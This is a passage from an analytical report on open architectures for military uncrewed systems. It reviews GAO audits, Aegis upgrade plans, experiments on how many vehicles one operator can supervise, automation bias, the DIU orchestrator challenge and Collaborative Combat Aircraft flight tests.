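The 2013 audit is the most relevant of these reviews to the frigate's problem because it covered the Pentagon's ten largest uncrewed aircraft programmes. Three of the Navy's four programmes had planned from the start to use open systems for their aircraft, control stations and payloads, but none of the six Army and Air Force programmes had. The Army was replacing its separate control stations with one that could fly all three of its aircraft types.

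The Army also found that holding the data rights to every payload interface on its Gray Eagle aircraft did not end its dependence on the prime contractor. The rights let other companies design payloads, but the Army lacked the expertise to integrate them.

The boldest claims were about UCS, the architecture for control station software. In a 2010 demonstration, ten applications took an average of less than two weeks to integrate, according to an official on the task force that developed UCS. Adding a new function to a traditional control station took about a year. The comparison may not be fair, because a demonstration can leave out much of the testing, security work and training that an operational station needs. The Pentagon also estimated that competition could cut the cost of software applications by up to 90 per cent, but GAO did not check this estimate against completed purchases.

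Programmes could not share UCS software until January 2013, six months before the audit appeared, so few savings could have shown up by then. Three programmes had no plans to adopt UCS. A small Navy aircraft already used similar software, and the Air Force was retiring its Predators and had cancelled a new ground station for the larger Global Hawk to save money. The Air Force had developed a second architecture without the other services and planned to use it alongside UCS on its Reaper aircraft. Contractors told GAO that adopting both would cost more.

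In a separate review, GAO reported that DreamHammer, a private company working on control systems for uncrewed vehicles, had cut its development time and costs by using existing code for its open interfaces. This supports reusing software but does not show how much a government buyer would save.

### Submarine sonar and the quality of the figures

Pentagon cost analysts told GAO that submarine combat systems were an example of openness saving money. Under a programme approved in 1996, the Navy combined six submarine sonar systems into one modular system that runs on commercial computers and uses components from many companies. The Navy has replaced the computers roughly every two years, according to RAND, an American research institute, in *Assessing Aegis Program Transition to an Open-Architecture Model* (2013).

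The table lists the sonar savings alongside other figures that GAO collected for its 2013 audit.

| Programme | Claimed saving | Compared with | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine sonar | 17% lower development and production costs | Not stated | Navy, 2009 |
| Submarine sonar | 13% lower operating and support costs | Not stated | Navy, 2009 |
| Submarine sonar | 80% less development time, with the first ship equipped in two years | "A decade or more" | Navy, 2009 |
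| Virginia-class submarines | $96 million of costs avoided since 2001 | Not stated | Navy, 2010 |
| Fire Scout uncrewed helicopter | New radar integrated in 18 months | An estimated three years under the old design | Programme officials |
| Triton uncrewed aircraft | Up to 66% less software testing (forecast) | Systems without an open design | Programme officials |
| Small Tactical uncrewed aircraft | New payloads integrated and tested in days or months (forecast) | Years on earlier programmes | Programme and contractor officials |

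The sonar figures deserve more weight than the forecasts because the Navy reported them after years of use. The cause of the savings is less clear, because the Navy opened the interfaces, merged six systems and switched to commercial computers in the same programme. A single company with a closed design could also have merged the systems and bought cheaper computers. Competition among component suppliers depended more directly on openness, but the published figures do not separate its effect from the rest.

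"Cost avoidance" is weaker evidence than a fall in spending, because it depends on an estimate of what the Navy would have spent otherwise. The Virginia-class figure works out to about $11 million a year. Fire Scout's 18 months is the actual time taken, but the three years it is compared with is an estimate by officials of the same programme.

### Aegis and more frequent upgrades

Aegis is the combat management system on the US Navy's main surface warships, and 84 ships had it when RAND studied it for the Navy. The Navy used to produce a new version every five or six years. A ship received one version when it was built and perhaps another at its midlife refit. Under the new plan, the Navy would introduce new software and new commercial computers every four years and upgrade ships already in service.

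In RAND's simulation, the average age of the fleet's software falls from 14 years to about 6, and that of its hardware from 14 to 8. RAND recommended releasing software and hardware upgrades two years apart, so that engineers could more easily tell which had caused a fault.

These results are projections based on the Navy's plans at the time. Much of the improvement comes from continuing to upgrade ships in service, which a navy could in principle also do with proprietary software. Such upgrades are much easier when the software is separate from special-purpose military hardware.

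The transition adds costs because the Navy must support the old version alongside the new one. RAND expected this to last more than 20 years, since the Navy was modernising only three or four ships a year and each took about a year. Each upgrade also has fixed costs for integration and testing, so upgrading more often on the same budget leaves less money for new capabilities.

*AEGIS Platforms*, a study from the Naval Postgraduate School's acquisition research programme, estimated that open architecture would save $26,543,824.56 in Aegis maintenance and upgrades and improve the return on investment by 71,967 per cent. The dollar figure deserves little trust, because nobody can forecast such savings to the cent. The return could improve that much only if it started near zero or if the analysts valued the results at hundreds of times their cost. Adler, Ahart and colleagues (2007), in *AEGIS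 platforms*, more cautiously called a closely related analysis a proof of concept for potential benefits.

### Policy since the 2025 audit

The Pentagon accepted all 14 of the audit's recommendations. By August 2026 it had carried out three, according to GAO. Those three led to a department-wide guidebook, a Navy guidebook and a more detailed Army guide. The 11 still open include recommendations to identify the money and staff MOSA needs and to coordinate MOSA across programmes. The Army and Air Force expect to finish most of their remaining work by March 2027.

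In November 2025, the Pentagon published an acquisition strategy that puts groups of programmes under "portfolio acquisition executives" and directs them to use modular open architectures as much as possible. This could improve coordination, because one official will be responsible for programmes that might share parts.

In June 2026, however, a Pentagon representative told GAO that the department planned to move away from setting MOSA requirements in policy. Instead, its leaders would tell all programmes that they were expected to use MOSA, and the department would focus on making it a core element of requests for bids. The department was not working on a method for estimating MOSA's costs. The legal duty does not depend on Pentagon policy, and GAO still described it as in force in July 2026.

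Auditors have long asked for better evidence. In 2009 GAO recommended a comprehensive analysis of uncrewed aircraft programmes, including the costs and benefits of alternative approaches. It later closed the recommendation because the Pentagon had not done the analysis. In 2013 GAO asked for measures to track the use of open systems. An official eventually said the department had not identified what to measure, and GAO closed that recommendation too.

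Pressure from leaders persuaded the Air Force's missile programme to accept higher costs now in the hope of cheaper upgrades later. But if leaders expect every programme to be open and nobody estimates the costs, some programmes will pay for interfaces they never use, and others will probably call their designs open when they are barely modular.

### Human oversight

None of these audits measured human oversight. GAO examined programmes, plans, costs and schedules, and RAND modelled the age of software and hardware. GAO came closest in its 2026 assessment, when it asked whether programmes used feedback from the equipment's future operators. Of 48 programmes, 45 did or planned to, but only 13 had or planned a formal agreement with users about development. Such feedback may lead to a clearer display, but using it does not show that an officer could stop Maker D's aircraft in time.

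More frequent upgrades could help or harm oversight. A crew might get a better warning display within four years instead of waiting for a midlife refit, but it would have to relearn parts of the system more often. RAND warned that a shortage of instructors, equipment and laboratory space could limit the Aegis plan, but did not assess the effect on training. A navy could test how upgrades affect oversight by giving crews the same task before and after one, and recording how long they take to notice a fault and halt a platform, and whether they can later explain what happened.

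## Experiments on one person supervising many vehicles

Most experiments on how many vehicles one person can supervise have used simulated vehicles. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites earlier simulations in which one person controlled one to twelve aircraft, or one to eight ground vehicles. The range is wide partly because some vehicles need far more attention than others.

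### The fan-out formula

Fan-out is the number of vehicles that one person can control effectively. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, tied it to a robot's neglect time, which is how long the robot can work alone before its performance drops too far. Suppose one of Maker B's boats can search alone for 90 seconds, and the officer then spends 15 seconds on it. During those 90 seconds, the officer can attend to six other boats for 15 seconds each, which makes seven in all. With NT for neglect time and IT for interaction time, the formula is:

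FO = NT / IT + 1 = 90 / 15 + 1 = 7

Cummings and Mitchell added WT, the time a vehicle spends waiting for attention:

FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

If each boat waits 30 seconds for the officer, fan-out falls to 90 / 45 + 1 = 3.

A vehicle may wait because the officer is busy with another one, since people can solve only one complex problem at a time. It may also wait because the officer hasn't noticed that it needs help. The time the officer spends working out what to do about a vehicle already counts as interaction time.

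Cummings and Mitchell present the result as an upper limit. The practical number is likely to be lower, partly because seven boats would keep the officer busy every second. They cite studies in which people performed much worse once they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. Five boats would take up 71 per cent of the officer's time, so four would be a safer number. The formula also assumes identical vehicles with independent tasks, whereas the vehicles in the search carry a mix of cameras, radar, sonar and weapons and are all looking for the same minelayer.

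Fan-out also does not measure how good the officer's judgement is. It rises from 7 to 10 if the officer hurries and spends 10 seconds on each boat instead of 15. Approving a strike on a fishing boat counts the same as approving one on the minelayer if both take equally long.

Researchers disagree about whether the basic formula, which leaves out waiting time, overestimates or underestimates how many vehicles one person can supervise. *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* found, from mathematics and simulation, that the largest workable team was always at least as big as the fan-out estimate. Its size depended on how much the interaction and neglect times varied and on the order in which the person attended to the robots. The answer probably also depends on how much waiting a force will tolerate, since a navy that accepts some idle boats can send out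 more of them.

Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *Fan-Out Revisited*, which compared predictions with the number of robots people actually managed. Both of the most common models predicted too many. The researchers argue that neglect time combines how long a robot can work alone with how long its operator thinks it can. If an officer distrusts a boat and checks it every 45 seconds, the basic formula gives a fan-out of 4, even though the boat could have run alone for 90 seconds. If the officer trusts the boat too much and returns after 150 seconds, it will have been working badly for a minute.

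In this model, the robot's ability sets the maximum number of vehicles one person can supervise, and the actual number falls further below that maximum the more the operator misjudges that ability. A more autonomous boat therefore doesn't help much until the crew has learned how long they can leave it unattended. With four makers, the crew has to learn this separately for each type of platform, and perhaps again after a software update.

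### Problems that nobody notices

Cummings and Mitchell measured waiting times in an experiment with 12 people, nine of whom were serving officers or in officer training. None had operated uncrewed aircraft in service. Each supervised four simulated aircraft on a mission to destroy air defences. After 90 to 120 minutes of training, they completed two half-hour sessions, one with 7 events that required a change of plan and one with 13.

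The software came in four versions, with three participants assigned to each:

- **Table:** a text table of targets and times.
- **Timeline:** the same information as a coloured timeline.
- **Advice:** the timeline, with busy periods highlighted and suggestions for avoiding them.
- **Veto:** the timeline, with software that armed and fired the weapons unless the participant objected within 30 seconds.

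With the first three versions, participants armed and fired the weapons by hand.

Most of the waiting came from problems the participant had not noticed. This waiting averaged 264 seconds, compared with 82 seconds for working out and sending a solution and 35 seconds in a queue behind another aircraft. Some participants forgot to fire at a target and left the aircraft circling. Others let an aircraft fly into a danger zone without trying to redirect it. When Cummings and Mitchell included the waits in the formula, predicted fan-out in the busier session fell by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the version. The smallest drop was for the veto version, the most automated of the four.

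A quicker control panel does little to help with a fault nobody has noticed. If the radar on one of Maker B's boats stops detecting anything, the boat can keep following its track and look healthy on the frigate's display. The officer needs the boat to report the fault, or the orchestration layer to flag that the boat has detected nothing for ten minutes in waters where the other boats keep detecting objects.

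Better graphics alone may not help much either. Participants with the timeline took about as long to solve problems as those with the table, and the difference was not statistically significant. But only three people used each version, so the experiment could have missed a small or moderate effect.

### One commander and a hundred vehicles

A far larger test took place in November 2021 at Fort Campbell, a US Army base, in the final field exercise of OFFSET, a swarm programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) studied a team in which one commander at a time wore a virtual reality headset and directed small aircraft and ground robots around a mock town. Adams, Hamell and Walker conclude that one person can supervise a swarm of 100 robots of different types.

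The commander rarely steered a vehicle. Groups of vehicles launched according to a plan written beforehand, and the commander then gave orders such as "survey this building". Central software could choose suitable vehicles nearby, which planned their own routes and flew home when their batteries ran low.

Over twelve shifts, sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and voice, as well as the noise in the room. An algorithm used these to estimate workload every five seconds. Of 12,181 estimates, 377 (3.1 per cent) were above the threshold for overload, which amounts to about half an hour in 17 hours.

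Some periods were much harder than average. On 16 November, with distinguished visitors watching, the team sent out as many vehicles as it could, and 16 per cent of the workload estimates in the first 35 minutes showed overload. The highest came while the commander was trying to work out which vehicles were stuck over the launch area and whether the returning ones had finished their tasks or been put out of action by simulated enemies. The longest continuous overload, 3 minutes and 35 seconds, came after most of the visitors had left, while the commander was trying to establish how many vehicles were still active and how many needed new batteries. Giving orders also raised the estimates, but both times the commander was mainly trying to find out what had already happened.

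On 17 November, another difficult shift, communications faults kept every vehicle on the ground for more than half an hour. The commander's workload still averaged 50.3 on a scale of 100 over the shift, almost the same as the 50.5 on the visitors' day, so the number of vehicles cannot explain the workload. When the first two aircraft took off, the display failed to show their task, and the commander fixed the software on the spot.

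Few naval officers could have done that, because both commanders in the study had helped develop the system, had been on the project for four years, and used the interface for several hours a week. A newly trained crew would probably do worse than these experts did with their own software.

The measurements have problems too. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the figures for visual workload came from a model, although one of the two commanders rated visual work as the largest part of the load. The estimates could also be too high, because stress raises the heart rate and the algorithm sometimes reported heavy physical work by a commander who wasn't very active. Because of rain, four of the twelve shifts took place in a hotel conference room, where all the vehicles were virtual.

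After the visitors left on 16 November, the commander used 103 different vehicles during the rest of the shift, including up to 30 virtual ones. They may not all have been active at once, because the aircraft's batteries lasted only 10 to 20 minutes. Other people changed those batteries and watched for safety hazards, and an experimenter relayed messages to and from the commander. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another OFFSET team that divided the work among five roles. Its commander set objectives and adjusted the plan but did not directly control the swarm, and a separate operator helped keep track of the situation. A navy estimating how many sailors it needs should count all of these people.

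The exercise also made targets easy to identify. Printed tags represented enemies, civilians and bombs, and the vehicles read each tag and looked up its meaning. Adams and colleagues measured workload, stress and fatigue, and reported that the commanders completed their missions. In the search for the minelayer, the officer would also have to decide whether a blurred shape was laying mines or hauling nets. The Fort Campbell results are good evidence that one expert can keep a large group of robots busy, but not that the same person can make many good decisions about targets.

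### Advice, vetoes and confirmation

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice uncritically. An officer is more tempted to do this when supervising more vehicles, because there is less time to check each recommendation.

Cummings and Mitchell saw something similar in the advice version of their software. Each suggestion removed one clash in the schedule but sometimes created another. Participants fixated on the suggestions and kept trying to perfect the schedule when they should have been watching the aircraft. In the busier session, they left problems unnoticed for longer than participants who only had to veto the software's actions. Their aircraft also spent as long in queues as those of participants who had only the table. Participants fixated even though the software showed the reason for each suggestion by highlighting the busy period it was meant to fix.

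The same results offer some evidence on whether making people act before a weapon fires keeps them alert. Participants with the advice version, who were in the loop because they had to arm and fire by hand, were no better at noticing problems than those with the veto version, who were on the loop. This doesn't show that vetoes are safer, because the experiment measured lost time, not attacks on the wrong target, and only three people used each version.

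An experiment must include some wrong advice to measure automation bias directly. Suppose 20 contacts appear during the search, and the software wrongly labels three of them as the minelayer. One group of officers sees only the labels, a second also sees the software's reasons, and a third records its own identification before the label appears. Researchers would count how many of the three wrong labels each group accepted and how many of the 17 correct ones it rejected.

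Showing officers the software's reasons could help or mislead them. If the software mislabelled a fishing rig as a mine rail, a picture of the object might let an officer see the error. But a fluent explanation might make a wrong label more convincing, particularly if a language model wrote the explanation afterwards. Officers could soon start clicking through an "Are you sure?" prompt without thinking. Asking for the officer's own view first seems more promising, because the officer has to look at the evidence before seeing the software's conclusion.

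Any such check takes time. In the earlier example, ten more seconds per interaction cut fan-out from 7 to 4.6. That reduction may be worthwhile for Maker D's armed aircraft, but it would be hard to justify for routine course changes by Maker A's camera aircraft.

### Orders in plain language

In January 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon's link to commercial technology companies, launched a competition for software that would let one person direct a mixed fleet in ordinary language. DIU's partners in the competition are the US Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. The software must turn spoken, typed or touch commands into instructions for the vehicles, according to DIU (2026). The competition offers up to $100 million in prizes. Companies work through a series of increasingly difficult stages, called sprints, and those that cannot complete one drop out.

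The Orchestrator Prize Challenge is more ambitious than the Navy's earlier swarm events. According to Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge*, one of those events used about a dozen boats in very simple manoeuvres, and another used choreographed movements. The new software has to coordinate vehicles that come from different makers and can make some decisions themselves. It is also meant for ordinary service members without special training, unlike the commanders at Fort Campbell.

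Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* quotes sample orders from the guidance for companies. "Place crafts 1-5 in echelon left" is fairly easy to interpret because it names the vehicles and a standard formation. Another order tells vehicles to hold position, save their batteries and "wait for further tasking unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". This order doesn't specify what counts as a threat or what the vehicles should do if one crosses the line. A human crew would probably know from their training and the rest of the plan, but the software has to get this information from another source, prompt the officer for it, or guess.

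If the software prompts for clarification too often, the officer loses much of the time that plain language was supposed to save. If it picks an interpretation without checking, the officer may believe that the vehicles will follow a plan they don't have. One solution is to have the software restate the order in a fixed form before acting, listing the vehicles, the definition of a threat and the response. The officer can then correct a misunderstanding while the communications link still works.

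An orchestrator could understand an order and restate it perfectly but still carry it out badly, since the language model in the *Agentic Harness* project was weakest at planning and checking the steps.

Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who leads the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, said that developers in the challenge must ensure the human "always maintains a clear understanding of what the system is doing and why". For lost links, the guidance quoted by Breaking Defense requires the display to show realistically whether the vehicles can communicate and what they are doing on their own, "preventing false assumptions of control".

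The guidance on lost links is the easier of the two to test. An examiner could secretly cut the links to four of the twelve platforms and ask the officer which ones would obey an order to stop. Testing whether someone understands why a system acted is harder. The software also has to keep working when the link is down, and if it changes the plan during that time, the officer's understanding will be out of date until contact returns.

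The Pentagon has not yet published results. Under the guidance, the stages were expected to follow one another over about six months, but the competition was still running in November. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports an official update of 19 November, which says the results will be released once the competition is complete. In the update, a Navy SEAL who helps run the programme said that the new capabilities reduce operators' workload, but the update gave no measurements.

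### How architecture could affect supervision

Neither Cummings and Mitchell nor Adams and colleagues compared an open system with a proprietary one. Their results suggest which features of a command system help the person using it, but readers can only infer whether either architecture has an advantage. The Orchestrator challenge could provide better evidence, since rival products face the same tasks, but the Pentagon would have to publish more than the winners' names. It would also have to publish how each product connects to the vehicles and how often its operators missed a problem or misunderstood an order. Even then, the most open product might win only because its company had better engineers.

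A single display can show vehicles from several makers without an open architecture. At Fort Campbell, the commander saw five models from four manufacturers on one display that the team had built. A proprietary orchestration layer could do the same for Makers A to D if its owner had enough access to their platforms.

The platforms also need to report their status in compatible terms. The commander at Fort Campbell had to work out whether returning vehicles had finished their tasks or had been put out of action. If Maker A's aircraft report "task complete", "low battery" and "fault" separately but Maker B's boats report only "returning", no display can show why the boats are coming back. A shared standard could require platforms to report the reason, and so could a single company that wrote all the software, if it thought to do so.

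Alerts pose a similar problem. More alerts and interruptions can increase mental workload, according to a survey of earlier research, *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018). If jamming cuts off all twelve platforms, the officer could get twelve alarms for one event. The orchestration layer could combine them into one if it could link them to the same cause, and shared fault codes and synchronised clocks would make this much easier. The officer should still be able to open the combined alarm, in case one platform has a different fault.

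Group control has a comparable drawback. The survey reports studies in which workload stayed about the same as swarms grew, because people directed the swarm as a whole and not each member. *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (Perkins, 2025) tested group control in a series of three experiments. Group control was necessary for supervising large numbers of vehicles, but it made individual vehicles harder to observe and direct, which are both part of human oversight. If Maker A's interface accepts orders only for all six aircraft together, the officer cannot recall the one about to fly into the helicopter's path. A navy should therefore ask for individual stop and status messages even if it expects to use group orders nearly all the time.

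Delays between systems reduce the number of vehicles one officer can supervise in the same way as extra confirmations. If a slow gateway adds ten seconds to every exchange with a boat while the officer waits, fan-out again falls from 7 to 4.6. Spending ten seconds finding the right window on one of four displays has the same effect. Switching between vehicles also takes mental effort, because the officer has to remember what each one was doing and why. Cummings and Mitchell could not separate the time this takes from the rest of the interaction time, because their software recorded when a participant clicked on an aircraft but not when the participant had understood its situation.

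Transferring control between stations can abruptly change the number of vehicles an operator supervises. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) studied such changes with 34 people recruited online in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*. Participants watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished during each clip, and participants had to name its colour and rate their workload from 1 to 7.

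When the number of drones changed by only two or four from one clip to the next, workload showed a clear pattern but accuracy did not. After a small decrease, people tended to report workload that was equal to or higher than when the number had stayed constant, as if they were still recovering from the larger group. After a small increase, they tended to report equal or lower workload. With changes of eight or more, the differences in workload faded, but accuracy fell after increases and improved after decreases.

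Hunt and colleagues suggest adding vehicles gradually and using larger changes to "shock" operators out of the leftover workload. Their accuracy results are evidence against using a large increase for this. The task was much simpler than supervision, and most systems would automatically report a missing drone. The clips were too short to show whether people recover after a minute or two.

The experiment is still relevant to the search. If the frigate is directing Maker C's two underwater vehicles and takes over all seven of the patrol aircraft's platforms, its officer goes from watching two vehicles to nine, an increase close to the size at which accuracy fell in the experiment. Taking over two or three at a time might be easier, if the interface allows it and the patrol aircraft can stay in contact that long. In an emergency, the frigate may have to accept all seven at once. The officer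 would then benefit from a list of each platform's current orders and any faults, with Maker D's armed aircraft at the top.

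## Flight tests, exercises and integration trials

Field trials test command software on real vehicles, where radios drop out, fuel runs low and soldiers get tired. They come closer to combat than experiments with simulated drones, but their results are often harder to determine. An armed service or a supplier usually runs the trial, decides what to measure and writes the main public account. The recent American accounts contain few measurements.

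### Three mission programs on two jets

The Air Force is testing two kinds of Collaborative Combat Aircraft. General Atomics' YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025, and Anduril's YFQ-44A followed in October. In February 2026, autonomous mission software from other companies began directing both jets through A-GRA, the government-owned interface between mission software and flight software.

Collins Aerospace's program, Sidekick, flew first, on the General Atomics jet. An operator switched it on from a ground console and sent mission commands to the jet for more than four hours. General Atomics reported that the jet carried them out accurately, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Integrates Open-Architecture for Mission Autonomy on CCAs* (2026). Collins praised the speed of the integration but did not say how long it took.

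A four-hour flight is long enough to expose some faults that a short demonstration would miss, such as a program that gradually runs out of memory. The operator's workload is less clear, because The Aviationist does not report how many commands the operator gave or how often they had to correct the jet. With those figures, and the time each command took, a navy could estimate how many such jets one officer could supervise.

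On 24 February, Anduril's jet used two mission programs in a single flight. It took off and flew itself to a set point, where Shield AI's Hivemind took over and ran a series of test cards, the written instructions for each part of a flight test. Anduril then switched to its own program, Lattice for Mission Autonomy, which repeated the same test points before the jet landed. Colonel Helfrich revealed the switch at a conference, but the details come from an Anduril release quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight*. Anduril described the test cards as representative of future missions, according to UK Defence Journal's *YFQ-44A tests dual autonomy stacks in flight*.

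Northrop Grumman has made a similar change on its Talon IQ test aircraft. According to a summary on Open Arsenal, Hivemind directed a combat air patrol and target-engagement manoeuvres before the aircraft returned to Northrop's own program, Prism. Hivemind has also flown on the US Navy's BQM-177 target drone and on a version of an Airbus helicopter.

Accounts differ on how many combinations of jet and software have flown. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Sidekick and Hivemind had both flown aircraft from both makers, and Open Arsenal repeats this as a claim about the two prototypes. But in the magazine's article, Ben Bradley of Shield AI said the company flew General Atomics' new jet in simulation. Hivemind's actual flights on a General Atomics aircraft were on the older MQ-20 Avenger. By the end of February, the companies had described in detail flights of three of the six possible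 combinations: Sidekick on the General Atomics jet, and Hivemind and Lattice on Anduril's.

When the tests began, Helfrich went further, saying in a U.S. Air Force statement that they proved the service was "not locked into a single solution or a single vendor". At that point, each of the two contracted programs had only one prototype for its flight tests. A later flight provided better evidence, because a company's jet switched in mid-air from a competitor's software to its own.

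### What a change of software leaves untested

During the February change, A-GRA let two separately written programs direct the same flight software, and the jet stayed under control while one replaced the other. This is valuable to buyers worried about lock-in, because a navy that disliked Maker D's mission software would at least know that another program could fly the aircraft.

Anduril switched from Hivemind to Lattice after Hivemind had finished its tests, so Lattice could start afresh. Changing software in the middle of a task would be harder. If Maker D's armed aircraft were circling a suspected minelayer under orders to hold fire, the new program would need the contact's history, the areas to avoid and, above all, the ban on weapon release. A navy would rarely need to change software in flight, but it would face a similar problem whenever an aircraft's software restarted after a fault.

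Repeating the same test points is a good way to compare programs because the airframe and much of the weather stay the same. But the second program flies a lighter aircraft, since the first has burned some of the fuel, so testers should alternate the order over several flights. They should also publish how accurately each program followed its instructions. Helfrich said only that Sidekick and Hivemind "performed as expected".

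Rehearsed manoeuvres do not measure performance in combat, where an opponent tries to make the software fail. Two programs could both pass the basic test points and still differ greatly in how they respond to a decoy or an unexpected missile. Lieutenant Colonel Jensen compared the Air Force's approach to training a student pilot, with harder tasks to come as confidence grows. The eventual goal is software as good as a highly proficient fighter pilot.

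The programs could also respond differently to jamming. A commander who had learned what one program does when the link fails could look for the aircraft in the wrong place after a switch to another. The Air Force could test this by cutting the link at the same point in the same task under each program and comparing what the jet does.

Groups of aircraft that run different programs also need separate tests. If two jets on crossing paths use the same program, a rule such as "the aircraft on the left gives way" settles which one turns. With different programs, both jets might give way, or neither might. A-GRA standardises how each program connects to its own aircraft, but the programs also need compatible rules for dealing with one another.

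Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior acquisition officer, said that people must be able to follow the software's decisions well enough to judge them intuitively, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Testers could check this by changing the mission software without telling the operators which program was running, then pausing the exercise at intervals to ask them what the jet would do next. If the operators' predictions became much worse after the change, they would need retraining, even if the new software had connected perfectly.

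### Control from a fighter's cockpit

The Air Force eventually wants pilots in crewed fighters to direct these jets. Companies began testing the idea with the MQ-20 as a stand-in. On 17 October 2025, the pilot of a Lockheed Martin F-22 fighter used a cockpit tablet to control an MQ-20 over Nevada through L3Harris radios. The companies paid for the demonstration, and General Atomics announced it a month later, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-22 Pilot Controls ‘CCA Surrogate’ Drone from Cockpit*.

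In another exercise, with the Air Force, an F-22 sent commands to an MQ-20 through a pilot's interface from a different supplier, Autonodyne. General Atomics' *GA-ASI and USAF Demonstrate Manned-Unmanned Teaming With F-22 and MQ-20* reports that the commands changed the drone's waypoints and directed it to fly a patrol and engage an airborne threat. Both trials combined equipment from at least three companies, but neither published account includes the number of failed commands or a measure of how much the drone distracted the pilot from flying.

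The purpose-built jets took longer to reach this stage. In the summer of 2026, both models flew beside crewed fighters, but those fighters did not control them. According to *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026), an F-22 pilot gave high-level instructions to a single Anduril jet in early October, and the jet's software carried out manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. The Air Force ran and announced the test, which showed that one pilot can direct one jet. A pilot directing four would have to divide their attention among them.

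In November, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reported that Hivemind had for the first time enabled the jets to fly in formation and use tactics for fighting enemy aircraft beyond visual range. This is a considerable advance on the basic test points of February, but a formation that relies on Hivemind provides little evidence about how Hivemind would work with Sidekick or Lattice. Four of the jets have also taken part in their largest evaluations so far, according to Aviation Week's *USAF Autonomous Fighters Undergoing Biggest Test Yet*.

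Anduril's jet has also fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile, over the Mojave Desert, at a digital target that existed only as data. The Air Force had first flown the jet with inert missiles to check how it handled, then tested the data link between aircraft and weapon in a simulated environment to confirm that the jet carried out an operator's commands precisely. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, only a human operator decides whether to release a weapon, and that operator keeps command of the aircraft "at all times".

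In the same announcement, General Dale White said that the jets can carry out the firing sequence autonomously "within pilot-defined parameters". The two statements are compatible if a person decides to fire and the software then carries out the sequence. How much control the person has depends on those parameters. A pilot who approves one missile at one tracked aircraft in the next ten seconds has more control than a pilot who approves an attack on anything hostile in a given area.

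Keeping the promise of command "at all times" also requires a working link. A demanding test would cut the link after the pilot's approval but before the launch, then change the target so that the approval no longer made sense. The live-fire test probably revealed little about how well the jet identifies targets, because the Air Force supplied the target as data.

### The selections of June 2026

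On 17 June 2026, the Air Force ordered both jets into production. It expects to have at least 150 by the end of the decade. DefenseScoop's *Air Force picks Anduril, General Atomics to build first operational CCA drones* (2026) reports that the Air Force judged the aircraft makers by schedule, cost and performance. Helfrich said that the price was classified but met or beat the goal of about $30 million per aircraft, roughly a third of the price of an F-35 fighter. The Air Force had let all five original bidders compete again, but it doesn't plan to reopen the contest for further aircraft of this first type.

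One of the General Atomics prototypes had crashed in April, shortly after take-off. The company blamed an autopilot miscalculation of the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity and corrected the software. Flights resumed after about a month according to DefenseScoop, or about six weeks according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*. Helfrich said the crash did not affect the selection. A buyer free to replace the mission software may still depend on the aircraft's maker to repair the autopilot.

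The Air Force left the choice of mission software open for longer. It gave Anduril, Shield AI and Collins six-month contracts to get their software as close as possible to the standard for initial operational capability, the point at which a unit can first use the jets in service. It will then keep one or two of the companies for another six months and choose a main supplier by summer 2027.

Three other companies, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman, are in a wider pool of six that can compete for work over six years. The Air Force can buy licences from any of the six during that time. It plans a large fly-off after three years to decide whether to keep the winner.

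These contract terms affect lock-in as much as the flight tests do. A-GRA makes it technically possible to use another program, and the six-year pool lets the Air Force buy one without starting a new competition. The Air Force will pay the full licence fee only if the software meets operators' needs, according to a release quoted by Trevithick (2026) in *USAF Orders Both General Atomics’ FQ-42 And Anduril’s FQ-44 Into Production*. That gives the winner a reason to keep improving its product after winning. But three years of training and tactics built around one program will still give its supplier an advantage at the fly-off.

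Anduril's entry into the software contest is some of the best evidence that an open interface can widen competition. In February, the Air Force was not considering Lattice for the first batch of jets, and Anduril appears to have developed Lattice with its own money. By June, it was one of the three finalists. But Anduril could demonstrate Lattice on its own jet, and a small software company without one might struggle to do the same.

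Anduril is also the only jet maker still competing to be the main software supplier, so it has to help Hivemind and Sidekick work well on its aircraft while competing against both. If Anduril's Lattice outperformed them on that aircraft, the Air Force would want to know whether Anduril's engineers had used knowledge of the jet that their rivals could not get through A-GRA. Flying all three programs on the General Atomics jet as well would help to answer this, because Anduril did not build that aircraft.

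### Two divisions, two command systems

The U.S. Army has been testing its new command system, Next Generation Command and Control, with large ground units. The first substantial trial, in March 2025, involved one battalion and its higher headquarters. Soldiers reported faster communications, smaller equipment and more complete data, according to the Army's *Army announces Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) prototype award* (2025). In July 2025, the Army awarded Anduril's team $99.6 million over 11 months to extend the prototype to the 4th Infantry Division. A team led by Lockheed Martin developed a different version for the 25th Infantry Division.

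| | 4th Infantry Division | 25th Infantry Division |
|---|---|---|
| Lead company | Anduril | Lockheed Martin |
| Starting point | A data layer built from scratch | C2 Fix, a modernised version of the existing network |
| Exercise in May 2026 | Ivy Mass, across two training areas in Colorado | Lightning Surge 3, from Hawaii, the continental United States and the Philippines |
| What the Army reported | The exercise stressed every part of the system at division scale, including through cyber and electronic attacks | One data platform joined sensors, weapons and airspace management |
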